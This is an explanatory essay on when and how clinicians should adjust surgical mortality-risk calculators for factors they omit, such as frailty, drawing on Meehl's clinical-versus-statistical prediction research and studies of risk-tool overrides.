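After conversion, the gap between the Scottish and the single-centre figures shrinks from nearly 8 percentage points to less than 3. The surgeon has reason to set the lowest figure aside, because it comes from a model that already accounts for muscle loss, and the calculator has no CT measurement. That leaves a risk of roughly 7% to 10% for a mildly frail patient, if the calculator accounts for frailty about as much as these studies do. If the calculator records functional status, as the American College of Surgeons' does, the true figure may be lower than one based on the audit's tool.

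The answer is quite different for a severely frail patient. Suppose that 80% of patients with these inputs score 1 to 3, 10% score 5, 7% score 6 and 3% score 7, leaving out 4 for simplicity. If their average risk is 4%, Isand's odds ratios put the risks for these four groups at about 1.4%, 7%, 17% and 34%. Two surgeons who estimate a frail patient's risk at 6% and 30% may therefore both be right, if the first is assessing a patient who scores 5 and the second a patient who scores 7.

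All of these data come from patients who had an operation. Palaniappan and colleagues think it very likely that surgeons judged some of the frailest patients too ill to benefit, and that these patients received palliative care and never entered the audit. The frail patients who did have surgery were probably the stronger ones. For a surgeon still deciding whether to operate, the published ratios are therefore probably somewhat too low, especially at the severe end of the scale.

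The calculation also assumes that the tool's starting estimate is correct for the group. Irem, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Laparotomy Outcomes Using the American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality*, compared predicted and actual deaths in 138 patients at two London hospitals. Among patients over 65, the American College of Surgeons' calculator predicted an average risk of 11.5% and the audit's preoperative score predicted 14.2%, while 20.3% died. The last figure is based on only 15 deaths, so chance may explain part of the gap. But if a tool underestimates risk for all older patients at a hospital, the hospital should correct that first. Otherwise its surgeons may attribute the underestimate to frailty when it affects fit patients too.

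### How much trust a missing factor should cost

A missing factor matters more when it spreads the risk more widely among people with the same inputs. The number of missing factors is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a tool. Suppose a calculator lacks five facts, each of which moves a patient's risk up or down by a tenth of a percentage point. Even if all five raise the risk, it goes only from 4% to 4.5%. Frailty is a single missing factor, but in the illustrative case it separates patients at 2.7% from patients at 8%.

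Statisticians can measure how much this spread reduces accuracy. For each patient, they square the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. The average over all patients is the mean squared error, or Brier score, and lower is better. If every patient in the example receives a prediction of 4%, the score is 0.04 × 0.96² + 0.96 × 0.04², which is 0.0384. Predictions of 8% for the frail and 2.7% for the rest lower it to about 0.0379.

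Knowing who is frail therefore cuts the mean squared error by only about 1.4%, although it doubles the estimate for the frail patients. Nearly all of the error comes from not knowing which individuals will die. A prediction of 8% is still far from the outcome for the 50 frail patients who die, and it is slightly worse than 4% for the 576 who survive. The reduction in mean squared error, about 0.0005, equals the variance of the two risks around their average of 4%, which gives a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

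The 1.4% is easier to judge alongside the results of real tools. In the London study, 11.6% of the patients died, so predicting 11.6% for everybody would have scored about 0.103. The audit's preoperative score, with all its inputs, achieved 0.078, an improvement of about 24%, and the American College of Surgeons' calculator achieved 0.094, an improvement of about 8%. If a full set of inputs removes at most a quarter of the error, one more input is unlikely to remove much.

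The surgeon's general trust in the calculator can stay almost the same, but their reliance on its estimate for the 78-year-old should change much more. A hospital deciding whether to keep using the calculator can reasonably look at its average performance, but the surgeon already knows that this patient is in the quarter of the group whose estimates are half what they should be.

The harm from a missing factor also depends on the decision threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the missing factor puts 626 of the 2,500 patients on the wrong side. With a threshold of 10%, it misplaces none, because 2.7%, 4% and 8% all lead to the same action. Even a small spread in risk can therefore change many decisions if it crosses the threshold, while a large spread that stays on one side changes none.

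### Deferring to a tool that has fewer facts

The odds calculation applies the requirement of total evidence, a philosophical principle that people should base a probability on everything relevant they know. A surgeon who accepts the calculator's 4% after seeing that the patient is frail leaves out part of the evidence, as does one who ignores the calculator and judges only by the patient's appearance.

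Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, describes deference as adopting an expert's probability as one's own. If a good weather forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain, a layperson should also believe the chance is 40%. Roussos defends doing this even with experts who are not perfectly calibrated, partly because we do not know in which direction they are wrong. That defence works for most of a calculator's faults, but not for its omission of frailty, because the surgeon knows in which direction that omission skews the estimate.

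The philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes between deferring to an expert because they have more data and deferring because they weigh data better. Often the same expert has both advantages, and then it makes sense to simply defer. A calculator built on data from millions of operations weighs age, sepsis and kidney failure better than a surgeon can, but here the surgeon has a fact that the calculator lacks. The surgeon should accept how the calculator weighs the factors it includes, then adjust its estimate for the missing fact.

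Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that when you defer completely to an adviser's judgement but have extra evidence, you should believe what you expect the adviser would believe if given that evidence. The surgeon could tell a human adviser about the frailty and ask again. The calculator has no field for frailty, so the surgeon uses the likelihood ratio to work out what its estimate would have been with frailty included.

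Following a rule of this kind does not show that the adviser deserves deference. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) imagine an expert who gives 80% to whichever of two possibilities is false. With enough extra information, even this expert would reach the right answer, so someone could follow the rule perfectly while thinking the expert's unaided opinions are worse than useless. They propose that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of one's own. They also say that deference can be limited to certain questions, as when we trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out old bananas. In surgery, the test is whether the calculator's estimates would lead to better decisions than the surgeon's own guess from the same recorded facts. If they would not, there is no point in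 carefully adjusting them for frailty.

### When nobody knows the ratio

For most missing factors, there is no study like Isand's. The surgeon may know that the patient lives alone, or has eaten little for a month, but have no idea how much more common this is among patients who die than among those who survive. The surgeon then cannot adjust the estimate precisely, but may not need to. It is enough to know whether any plausible ratio would move the estimate across the threshold.

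The ratio needed to reach the threshold is the odds at the threshold divided by the tool's odds. For a 4% estimate and a 5% threshold, it is (1/19) / (1/24), or about 1.26. The table below gives the ratio for other starting estimates.

| Tool's estimate | Ratio needed to reach 5% | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 11.0 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 3% | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 4% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
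| 8% | Already above | 1.3 |

Next the surgeon sets limits on the ratio. If the factor could not plausibly protect the patient, the ratio is at least 1. A crude ratio from a general study is usually a reasonable upper limit, because the factor's overlap with the tool's inputs normally shrinks the ratio. Sometimes, though, the ratio is higher than the crude one. For example, a factor that is more common among younger patients can look harmless in a crude comparison but matter a great deal among patients of the same age.

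We can also set an upper limit on the risk without a study of outcomes if we have a rough idea of how common the factor is. Even if every patient who died had the factor, the average risk for patients with it could not exceed the tool's estimate divided by their share of the group. If the tool's estimate is 4% and a quarter of patients with these inputs are frail, the average risk for the frail patients cannot be above 4%/0.25, or 16%. A surgeon who puts the risk at 30% for every frail patient can be right only if far fewer of these patients are frail or the tool's estimate is too low for the whole group. The limit is useful only for common factors, because if just 3% of patients had the factor, the calculation would allow a risk of 100%.

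Suppose the surgeon settles on a ratio between 1.5 and 3 for the 78-year-old. The risk is then between 5.9% and 11.1%. That whole range is above 5%, so the surgeon can arrange critical care without estimating the ratio more precisely. The national audit's rule for frail patients would lead to the same decision. If the calculator had given 1%, the same ratios would produce risks of 1.5% to 2.9%, and frailty would not change the decision about critical care.

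This test works only if the threshold is a level of actual risk, and some published cut-offs are tied to a particular tool. *30-Day mortality risk predictors for emergency laparotomy* compared four tools at a British district hospital, with cut-offs of 2% for SORT, 4% for the American College of Surgeons' calculator, 6% for P-POSSUM and 8% for the audit's tool. A cut-off suited to one tool's raw output may partly make up for that tool's tendency to overestimate or underestimate risk, so comparing an adjusted estimate with it could correct the same error twice. The study also found that only 53.3% of the patients who died had estimates above 4% on the American College of Surgeons' calculator, which is a reason to check low estimates for missing factors.

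The decision is hard when the plausible range spans the threshold. With an estimate of 2%, ratios of 1.5 to 3 give risks of 3.0% to 5.8%, and the decision about critical care depends on where in that range the patient falls. Better information is then worth some effort. A daughter may know whether the patient was walking to the shops last month, and a geriatrician can rate frailty more carefully than a surgeon can from the end of the bed.

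If there is no time for that, the surgeon should act on the average of the plausible risks, weighted by how likely each seems. If 3.0% and 5.8% seem equally likely, the average is 4.4%, which is below the threshold. Always acting on the worst case would in effect lower the hospital's threshold for any patient someone had doubts about. A hospital that wants to be that cautious can openly lower the threshold for all its patients.

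## When to leave the tool's output alone

The adjustment for frailty rests on studies that counted deaths among frail and fit patients. Most people who disagree with a tool have no comparable evidence, only a strong sense that this case is different. Researchers have been testing that sense since the 1920s. On average, clinicians who depart from a formula are right no more often than the formula, even when they know things it leaves out. There are exceptions, but they are hard to recognise in advance.

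### Meehl's broken leg

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the problem in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a parole board wants to predict from a prisoner's file whether he will break parole. The board can think the facts over and form a judgement, or put them into a formula or a table of past outcomes. Meehl collected about 20 studies that compared the two methods. The formula was at least as accurate as the clinicians in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

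Meehl also described a case, retold in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), in which following the formula would be absurd. A table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance near zero.

It is safe to lower the formula's 90% for a broken leg because, as Grove and Meehl point out, any observer can see a leg in a cast, and everyone knows from ordinary experience that it keeps people at home. The conclusion does not depend on anyone's theory or training. A broken leg is also rare, which is why the formula omits it. Too few of the professor's past Fridays involved a broken leg to affect the 90%, so lowering the figure does not count the leg twice.

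Grove and Meehl accept that many different rare facts could together affect a sizeable share of cases. In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl considered clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions, but thought that where a formula existed, they should set a high threshold for departing from it.

### Whether frailty is a broken leg

Frailty is too common to count as a broken leg. More than a third of the older patients whom the national audit assessed were frail, so the calculator's estimate already reflects part of frailty's effect. Frailty is also common enough for researchers to measure its effect, unlike the professor's broken leg.

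Severe frailty is easier to see than mild frailty. Two clinicians will agree that someone who has been bedbound for a year is frail, but they may disagree about whether an acutely ill patient scores 4 or 5 on the Clinical Frailty Scale (CFS).

Few people would doubt that frailty raises the risk of death, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the worked example, frailty raised the risk from 4% to 8%, so 92 of every 100 frail patients would still survive. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, whereas the broken leg, which lowered the professor's chance from 90% to 1%, had a ratio of about 1/900. A closer surgical equivalent of the broken leg would be a scan showing that almost all of the patient's bowel has died, because a surgeon who saw it would disregard the 4% estimate.

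Frailty therefore justifies a modest adjustment. A surgeon who raises the calculator's estimate from 4% to 8% is still relying mostly on the calculator. Raising it to 30% because a patient is mildly frail treats frailty as a "broken leg", a fact decisive enough to override the calculator.

### The record of clinicians and formulas

Grove and his colleagues later gathered 136 studies, with 617 comparisons between human judgement and a formula or other fixed procedure. The predictions ranged from medical diagnoses to parole violations and business failures. The researchers called one method clearly better only if its advantage was at least about as large as getting 60% of predictions right rather than 50%. Recht reports that, in the results they published in 2000, formulas were clearly better in about 46% of the studies, clinicians were clearly better in about 6%, and the two were roughly equal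 in the rest.

In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information that went into the formula and more, and in no study did the formula have more information than the clinicians. In 1943, for example, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their high-school record. The counsellors had both, along with other test results, an eight-page form that the student had filled in, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

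Meeting the person did not help much in parole decisions either. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania. The parole board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one case, yet the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to what parolees did over the next year. The highest correlation with any outcome was 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A model using only three facts about the prisoner's record reached 0.22, which is still weak.

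Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight studies that favoured clinicians, and they attributed these results to chance and the clinicians' extra information. Dawes and colleagues take the medical exceptions more seriously. In one, a critical care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score for intensive care. In another, doctors who saw the patients made more accurate diagnoses than a formula. The examinations may have revealed useful facts that the formulas lacked. The surgeon may also know useful facts that the tool lacks, so these exceptions deserve more weight here than a count of all 136 studies would give them. However, the advantage may not last, since a later version of the score, APACHE-III, was more accurate than such judgements.

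The overall record is also evidence about how well overrides work. Suppose a clinician and a formula each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and disagree on 100. They score the same on the other 900, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. A clinician who was right in 60 of the 100 would finish with 20 more correct predictions than the formula. Clinicians rarely finish ahead, so Grove and Meehl conclude that clinicians' departures from the formula tend to be wrong. That is a little too strong for the many studies that ended roughly level, where the clinicians must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

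Grove and Meehl add that many disagreements arise because the clinician has weighted the same information differently, or inconsistently, and not because of a special fact. Bad overrides could therefore far outnumber good ones. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, 10 of the 100 disagreements are real broken-leg cases.

| Who decides when the two disagree | Correct in 10 broken-leg cases | Correct in 90 other cases | Total correct |
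|---|---|---|---|
| Always the clinician | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| Always the formula | 1 | 54 | 55 |
| The clinician in broken-leg cases only | 9 | 54 | 63 |

Here the clinician does worse than the formula overall, but banning all overrides would lose eight correct predictions. The best policy is to override rarely, which works only if clinicians can tell the 10 cases from the 90. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether they can.

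Most of this research did not have people deliberately correct a formula's answer, but Dawes and colleagues describe a few experiments that did. In one, researchers told participants picking the winners of a baseball award that a simple rule about team standings was right 70% of the time. Participants who knew less about baseball did better than the experts, apparently because they followed the rule more often. On average, both groups got fewer right than if they had always followed the rule. An earlier experiment had a similar result with experts diagnosing psychiatric patients from a personality test. Dawes and colleagues concede that researchers have tested this in only a few settings.

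### Why extra information helps so little

People see too many exceptions to a formula. A clinician remembers the patient for whom the formula was wrong and the hunch was right, and forgets the hunches that were wrong. A clinician who corrects some of the formula's mistakes by overriding it will also introduce new ones, unless the clinician is never wrong.

A feature that looks exceptional may also be ordinary. The psychologist Robyn Dawes worked on graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, where the department planned to reject all applicants below a cut-off based on grades and test scores. Dawes told the committee that the screening was in place, but secretly passed on any applicant below the cut-off who had a particular strength. His colleagues rated none of them highly enough to have a realistic chance of admission, because for each one there was an applicant above the cut-off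 with a comparable strength. A surgeon may likewise be struck by how lively a 78-year-old is and lower the tool's 4% estimate, although many of the patients it was based on were just as lively.

Clinicians also weight the same facts differently from one case to the next. In 1970 Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who used a personality test to distinguish psychosis from neurosis. He fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements to reproduce the weights that person seemed to give each part of the test. Every equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the weights consistently. Grove and Meehl report that the improvement was small but appeared again in 15 studies of other tasks.

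This inconsistency can cancel the benefit of private information. A surgeon may be right that frailty matters, yet add four percentage points for it on Monday and fifteen on Thursday. *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, by Dana and Thomas (2006), suggests that clinicians should supply information that tables of past outcomes cannot capture, but that a fixed rule should combine it. In one of their experiments, people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of smaller judgements.

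Clinicians seldom get the feedback they would need to correct these faults through practice. Dawes and colleagues question how many clinical psychologists check their predictions against their clients' lives years later, and those who do may misremember what they predicted. Even good feedback may not be enough: in a 1965 study, Goldberg told judges immediately whether they were right, over 861 trials, but their accuracy still did not come close to that of an equation that gave equal weight to four test scores. Surgeons get better feedback than most psychologists because they usually learn whether a patient survived 30 days. But when the risk of death is 4%, most patients survive even if the surgeon's estimates are far too low, so the error is hard to notice.

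### Whether averages are a fair test

Recht accepts that formulas have the better record but argues that the comparison is biased in their favour. Once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success, he says, a statistical rule is almost bound to win.

The reasoning uses the Brier score. Take a group of patients with the same inputs, of whom a share q die, and give each of them the same predicted risk p. The group's average score is:

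q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the prediction, so the score is lowest, which is best, when p equals q, the death rate in the group. If future patients resemble past ones, a rule that estimates q from past records will be very hard to beat. Recht shows that under other scoring methods, too, the best prediction depends only on the death rate among people with the same inputs.

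This explains why clinicians do not beat a good formula when both have the same facts. It is less useful for private information, because the proof requires everyone with the same inputs to get the same prediction. A surgeon who can see frailty can split the group. The same algebra then applies to each part, and the best predictions in the worked example become 8% for frail patients and 2.7% for the others. Under scoring by averages, this change would improve the surgeon's score, but only slightly. Sarbin's counsellors could have gained from what they knew in the same way, so the scoring method does not explain why they didn't.

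Grove and Meehl use a thought experiment to answer the objection that averages are irrelevant to a patient who will have the operation only once. A dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and offers two revolvers, one with a single round in its six chambers and the other with five. Although the prisoner will play only once, it would be foolish to think the choice of gun made no difference.

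Others can also check a surgeon's claim that "this one is different." One death or survival cannot show whether 4% or 30% was the better estimate, but the results of a hundred such claims can. At the end of his 1954 book, Meehl wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word," in the sense that we should find out how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and ignore them if the table is still more accurate.

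Recht doesn't want the actuary to have the last word, and his best reason is that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the evaluation leaves out. For the 78-year-old, staying out of a nursing home is such a benefit, but it affects the decision and not the 4% estimate. Recht also warns that medical risk tools become unreliable within years but can go unrevised for decades, and that people who always defer to a tool may lose their own skill. A hospital should heed both warnings when it maintains its tools and trains its staff, but they don't help a surgeon decide how far to move one patient's estimate.

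### When overrides help and when they harm

Some overrides do improve decisions. A software fault in Allegheny County's child-protection tool gave researchers an unusual chance to study this. For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so hotline staff saw scores that were too high or too low, though most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the staff's decisions in 11,802 referrals, some from before the tool was introduced.

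The staff partly compensated for the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The results supported these choices, as more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high, except near the top of the scale. The tool marked the cases it scored as riskiest for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66% of all cases with this label and 57% of those labelled by mistake.

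De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study is encouraging evidence that people can catch a faulty input. It is weaker evidence about missing factors, because the staff were often looking at correct versions of facts that the tool was supposed to use. The researchers also mainly compared the staff's decisions with the tool's own corrected score, and that comparison cannot show whether the staff would have improved on a tool that was working properly.

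In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested directly for private information. They studied 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23, uses nine inputs to estimate which patients will need hospital treatment. The inputs don't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The researchers counted an adverse outcome if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

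| Who gets admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Share of patients with an adverse outcome admitted | Share of other patients sent home | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% | 53% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

Most of the simple cut-offs beat the doctors in the last column, but that column gives a needless night in hospital the same weight as sending home someone who is about to bleed badly. The cut-off with the most correct decisions would have sent home 27% of the patients who had an adverse outcome. The doctors admitted 99% of these patients. Compared with the cut-off that admitted the same share, they correctly sent home slightly more of the patients who had no adverse outcome. This supports Recht's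 point about the choice of score.

To test whether the doctors used information beyond the score's nine inputs, Alur and colleagues paired patients whose inputs were identical and swapped the doctors' decisions within some of the pairs. If the doctors had been using only those inputs, a swap would have been as likely to remove a mistake as to add one. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added mistakes and only 2 would have removed any, so the doctors must have been using other information. In the other 956 pairs, a swap would not have changed the number of mistakes, so the study shows that useful private information exists, but not that it is common.

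In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, the same team (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the doctors' judgement would improve predictions. They divided the patients into seven groups within which simple models could not usefully separate high from low risk. Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions for every group lowered the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 test patients, a difference that chance could explain. The doctors' judgement was much more useful in some groups than in others. Under one policy, doctors would decide only for the group where their judgement helped most, about 14% of patients, and a fixed rule would decide for everyone else. Among patients who had no adverse outcome, the share admitted would fall from 77.0% to 53.6%. But the policy would catch only 97.4% of adverse outcomes, and the researchers warn that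 guidelines call for at least 99%.

Overrides have a worse record in criminal justice, where officers use scores to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. Many of these tools let the officer change the result. Supporters argue, according to *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, that officers can add facts the tool lacks, such as a young person's behaviour towards officials or a history of abuse by parents. Cohen points out in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that an override differs from unaided judgement because the officer has presumably considered the score. One might therefore expect overrides to do better than the clinicians' judgements in Meehl's studies.

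*An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that, in the records of 40,539 people in Ontario, risk levels adjusted by officers generally predicted reoffending less well than the tool's original results. Officers overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised the risk level. Caution alone cannot explain the worse predictions, because the study measured how well the tool ranked people, and raising everyone's risk equally would not have changed the ranking. Officers must often have raised the risk level of the wrong people.

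Those overrides do not look like responses to broken legs. They were frequent and almost always in the same direction, with officers raising the level for about 14.5% of people and lowering it for about 0.9%. If officers had been responding to facts that the tool lacked, we would expect many more of those facts to be reassuring. Their use of overrides also varied with gender, race and the type of offence, which suggests that some were reacting to broad categories rather than to unusual facts about individuals. The emergency doctors, by contrast, could question and examine their patients.

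An officer may also raise a score to get someone more help. MHS, which publishes a widely used offender assessment, advises against this in *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* and recommends treating the problem without changing the score. Similarly, a surgeon who wants a critical care bed for a patient with poor support at home should ask for the bed and give the real reason, because an inflated risk of death would mislead the patient and everyone else who reads the notes.

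### Keeping score of overrides

A hospital can check whether its surgeons' overrides are more accurate than the calculator's estimates, but it needs many overrides to do so. Suppose surgeons raise the estimated risk of death from 4% to 8% for 100 patients. The calculator's estimate implies four deaths and the surgeons' estimate implies eight. If six patients die, the hospital can't tell which estimate was closer. With 500 patients, the estimates imply 20 and 40 deaths, and chance is unlikely to hide a difference that large. Few surgeons will override the calculator that often, so the hospital would have to pool records across surgeons and years.

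Successful overrides can also look like mistakes. If clinicians send patients to critical care because of the higher estimate, and that care saves some of them, the death rate will fall towards the calculator's 4%. Dawes and colleagues consider a similar explanation for staff who seemed bad at predicting violence on a psychiatric ward, because the staff may have taken precautions with the patients who worried them. They are wary of this explanation, since people can always invent such an excuse for a poor record. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording what care each patient received and comparing patients who had similar care.

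The record should include cases in which the surgeon considered overriding the tool but didn't. Otherwise the hospital will learn how often overrides were wrong but not how often the surgeon missed a good one. If the same reason for overriding keeps appearing and the outcomes support it, Dawes and colleagues would add it to the formula, where it would get the same weight every time.

Before overriding a tool, a decision-maker can work through the following checks:

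- Name the fact behind the override. "CFS of 6 before this illness" is a reason that others can examine, while "I have a bad feeling" is a prompt to look for one.
- Confirm that the fact is not among the inputs, and that no proxy already covers most of it. If an input is simply wrong, correct it and run the tool again.
- Ask whether a colleague who saw the same patient would report the same fact.
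- Consider how common the fact is among people with the same inputs. For a common factor such as frailty, use a measured adjustment or a standing rule, and keep outright exceptions for rare and decisive facts.
- Check whether any plausible effect would carry the risk across the decision threshold. If none would, leave the output alone.
- Ask whether the opposite fact would have led to an equally large change in the other direction.
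- If the reason concerns the patient's wishes or the help they need, change the plan and leave the estimate as it is.
- Before the outcome is known, write down the tool's estimate, the new estimate, the reason and the decision. Add the care given and the outcome later, and review the pooled results at fixed intervals.

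## Formal ways to add clinical judgement to a score

With the checks above, each surgeon decides when to depart from a tool and by how much. Designers can instead build clinical judgement into the tool, and surgical teams already use three designs of this kind. The American College of Surgeons' calculator has a button that raises the risk estimate. One version of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a British calculator, takes the clinical team's estimate as an input. The National Emergency Laparotomy Audit classes a patient as high-risk if the patient's score, a frailty rating or a clinician's judgement indicates it.

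These designs can give very different results for the same patient. Suppose each tool puts the 78-year-old's risk of death at 4%, but the team, seeing that the patient is frail, thinks 8% is closer. One press of the College's button could raise the estimate to 9.6%. The SORT equation would give 4.0%. The audit's rule would give no new percentage but would class the patient as high-risk, which normally means a critical care bed.

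### A button that raises the estimate

Bilimoria and colleagues added the adjustment because a patient may have risk factors that the calculator does not cover. The surgeon can leave the estimate alone or raise it by one or two steps. Each step is one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the predicted risks for the same operation. For hemicolectomy, which removes part of the colon, the average predicted risk of death was 1.2%. One step raised it to 9.6% and two steps to 17.9%.

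In the 2013 description, the steps work as minimum levels. A patient whose estimate is below 9.6% moves up to 9.6% after one step, and a patient who is already above that level stays put. The effect on the odds of death therefore depends on where the patient started:

| Calculator's estimate | After one step | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.6% | 21 |
| 1.2% | 9.6% | 8.7 |
| 4% | 9.6% | 2.5 |
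| 8% | 9.6% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 20% | 1 |

The surgeon may have noticed the same thing about all five patients. For the 78-year-old, the result happens to fall within the 7% to 10% that the frailty studies support. The increase is far too large for the patient at 0.5%, and the patient at 20% gets no increase, even from two steps. The adjustment also discards information, because the first four patients end up with the same risk although there were good reasons for the calculator's different estimates.

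The size of the adjustment depends on how much patients differ on facts the calculator already has, not on the missing factor. Bilimoria and colleagues describe the adjustment as a move within the estimate's confidence interval, but the standard deviation they use measures the spread between patients. Predicted risks for hemicolectomy ran from 0.1% to 95.7%, and a minority of very ill patients can increase the standard deviation, and therefore the adjustment, for everyone else.

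One step also raises the estimated risk of every outcome on the screen, so a surgeon worried about one complication cannot raise the estimate for that one alone. For an average hemicolectomy patient, one step multiplies the estimated risk of death by eight but raises the estimated risk of a wound infection only from 12.4% to 17.6%.

The button cannot lower a patient's estimated risk, although the College acknowledges in its notice that omitted factors can lower the risk. Raising some patients' estimates without lowering any inflates the total number of predicted deaths. If surgeons raise the estimates for 100 of 1,000 average hemicolectomy patients by one step, the total rises from about 12 to about 20.

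The 2013 test of the adjustment measured whether surgeons used it in the same way, not whether it made the risks more accurate. The developers wrote 10 case scenarios that included complications the calculator does not ask for, and showed them to 80 surgeons at a conference. They counted a surgeon as agreeing with the others if the answer was within one point of the most common answer on a five-point scale. Agreement ranged from 80% to 100%, but this standard is lenient. If the most common answer was 3, then 2 and 4 also counted, so people answering at random would have agreed 60% of the time. The developers acknowledge that they have no quantitative evidence that the adjusted risks are more accurate, and that other inputs may already reflect the extra illnesses indirectly.

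The College appears to have kept the button. The American College of Surgeons' *Welcome to the ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* gives the current version as 4.0.4, with parameters last updated in April 2026. The College's list of frequently asked questions still describes a "Surgeon Adjustment of Risk" button on the results screen. Parts of that list may be out of date, because it is undated and mentions 4.3 million operations, while the College's newer description mentions 5 million. Its wording is also looser. It describes the button as increasing the predicted risk by one or two standard deviations, which could mean adding them to the patient's own estimate. If so, one step would raise the 78-year-old's risk from 4% to about 12%. A surgeon can check this by comparing the risk shown before and after pressing the button.

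### Making the team's estimate an input

SORT estimates the risk of death within 30 days of surgery from six facts known before the operation, according to Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*. Wong, Harris and colleagues (2020), in *Developing and validating subjective and objective risk-assessment measures for predicting mortality*, tested whether clinical teams could improve on it. For one week in 2017, teams at 274 hospitals in the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand estimated each patient's risk of death before the operation. They chose one of six bands, from under 1% to over 50%. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that combined the two estimates:

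ln(R / (1 − R)) = β₀ + β₁X_subjective + β₂X_objective

R is the combined risk of death, X_subjective is the team's band and X_objective is SORT's percentage. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. Each band has its own weight, and the weights come from 17,845 patients whose teams had relied on clinical judgement or ASA class alone. Of these patients, 188 died.

The next table uses the published weights to work out the combined risk for three SORT estimates.

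| Team's estimate | SORT gives 1% | SORT gives 4% | SORT gives 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 1% to 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2.6% to 5% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| 5.1% to 10% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| 10.1% to 50% | 9.9% | 11.0% | 19.1% |
| Over 50% | 20.8% | 22.9% | 36.1% |

For the 78-year-old whose risk the team put at 8%, the equation gives 4.0%, which still accounts for the frailty. If the patient had not been frail, the team might have chosen the band from 2.6% to 5%, and the combined risk would have been 2.0%. Including the frailty therefore doubles the estimated risk, about as much as in the odds calculation. The starting point is lower than in that calculation because both SORT and the teams overestimated risk in this study, and the regression corrects for both.

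The regression also accounts for double counting. A team's estimate reflects the patient's age and illness as well as frailty, so it repeats much of what SORT already includes. Fitting both weights at once shows how much each estimate adds to the other, which a surgeon would struggle to work out at the bedside.

One weakness is that SORT has little influence at low risks. Raising SORT's estimate from 1% to 4% multiplies the combined odds by only 1.13, partly because the equation uses SORT's percentage and not its odds. Half of the patients had a SORT risk of 0.4% or less, so for most people the combined figure depends mainly on the team's judgement, and SORT will do little to correct a careless one.

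Across all 22,631 patients in the study, SORT had an AUROC of 0.90. In the 17,845 patients used for the comparison, the AUROC was 0.89 for the teams' judgement, 0.90 for SORT and 0.92 for the two combined. The difference between SORT and the teams could be due to chance, but the combined model's advantage over either is unlikely to be. The researchers adjusted the 0.92 downwards because they had tested the combined model on the same patients they used to build it, and they did not test it at new hospitals.

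They also calculated net benefit, a measure that takes account of the decision threshold:

net benefit = (true alarms / patients) − (false alarms / patients) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the threshold. Among patients classed as high-risk, those who die are true alarms and those who survive are false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, t / (1 − t) is 1/19, so 19 false alarms cancel out one true alarm. The combined model had a higher net benefit than SORT alone at almost every threshold.

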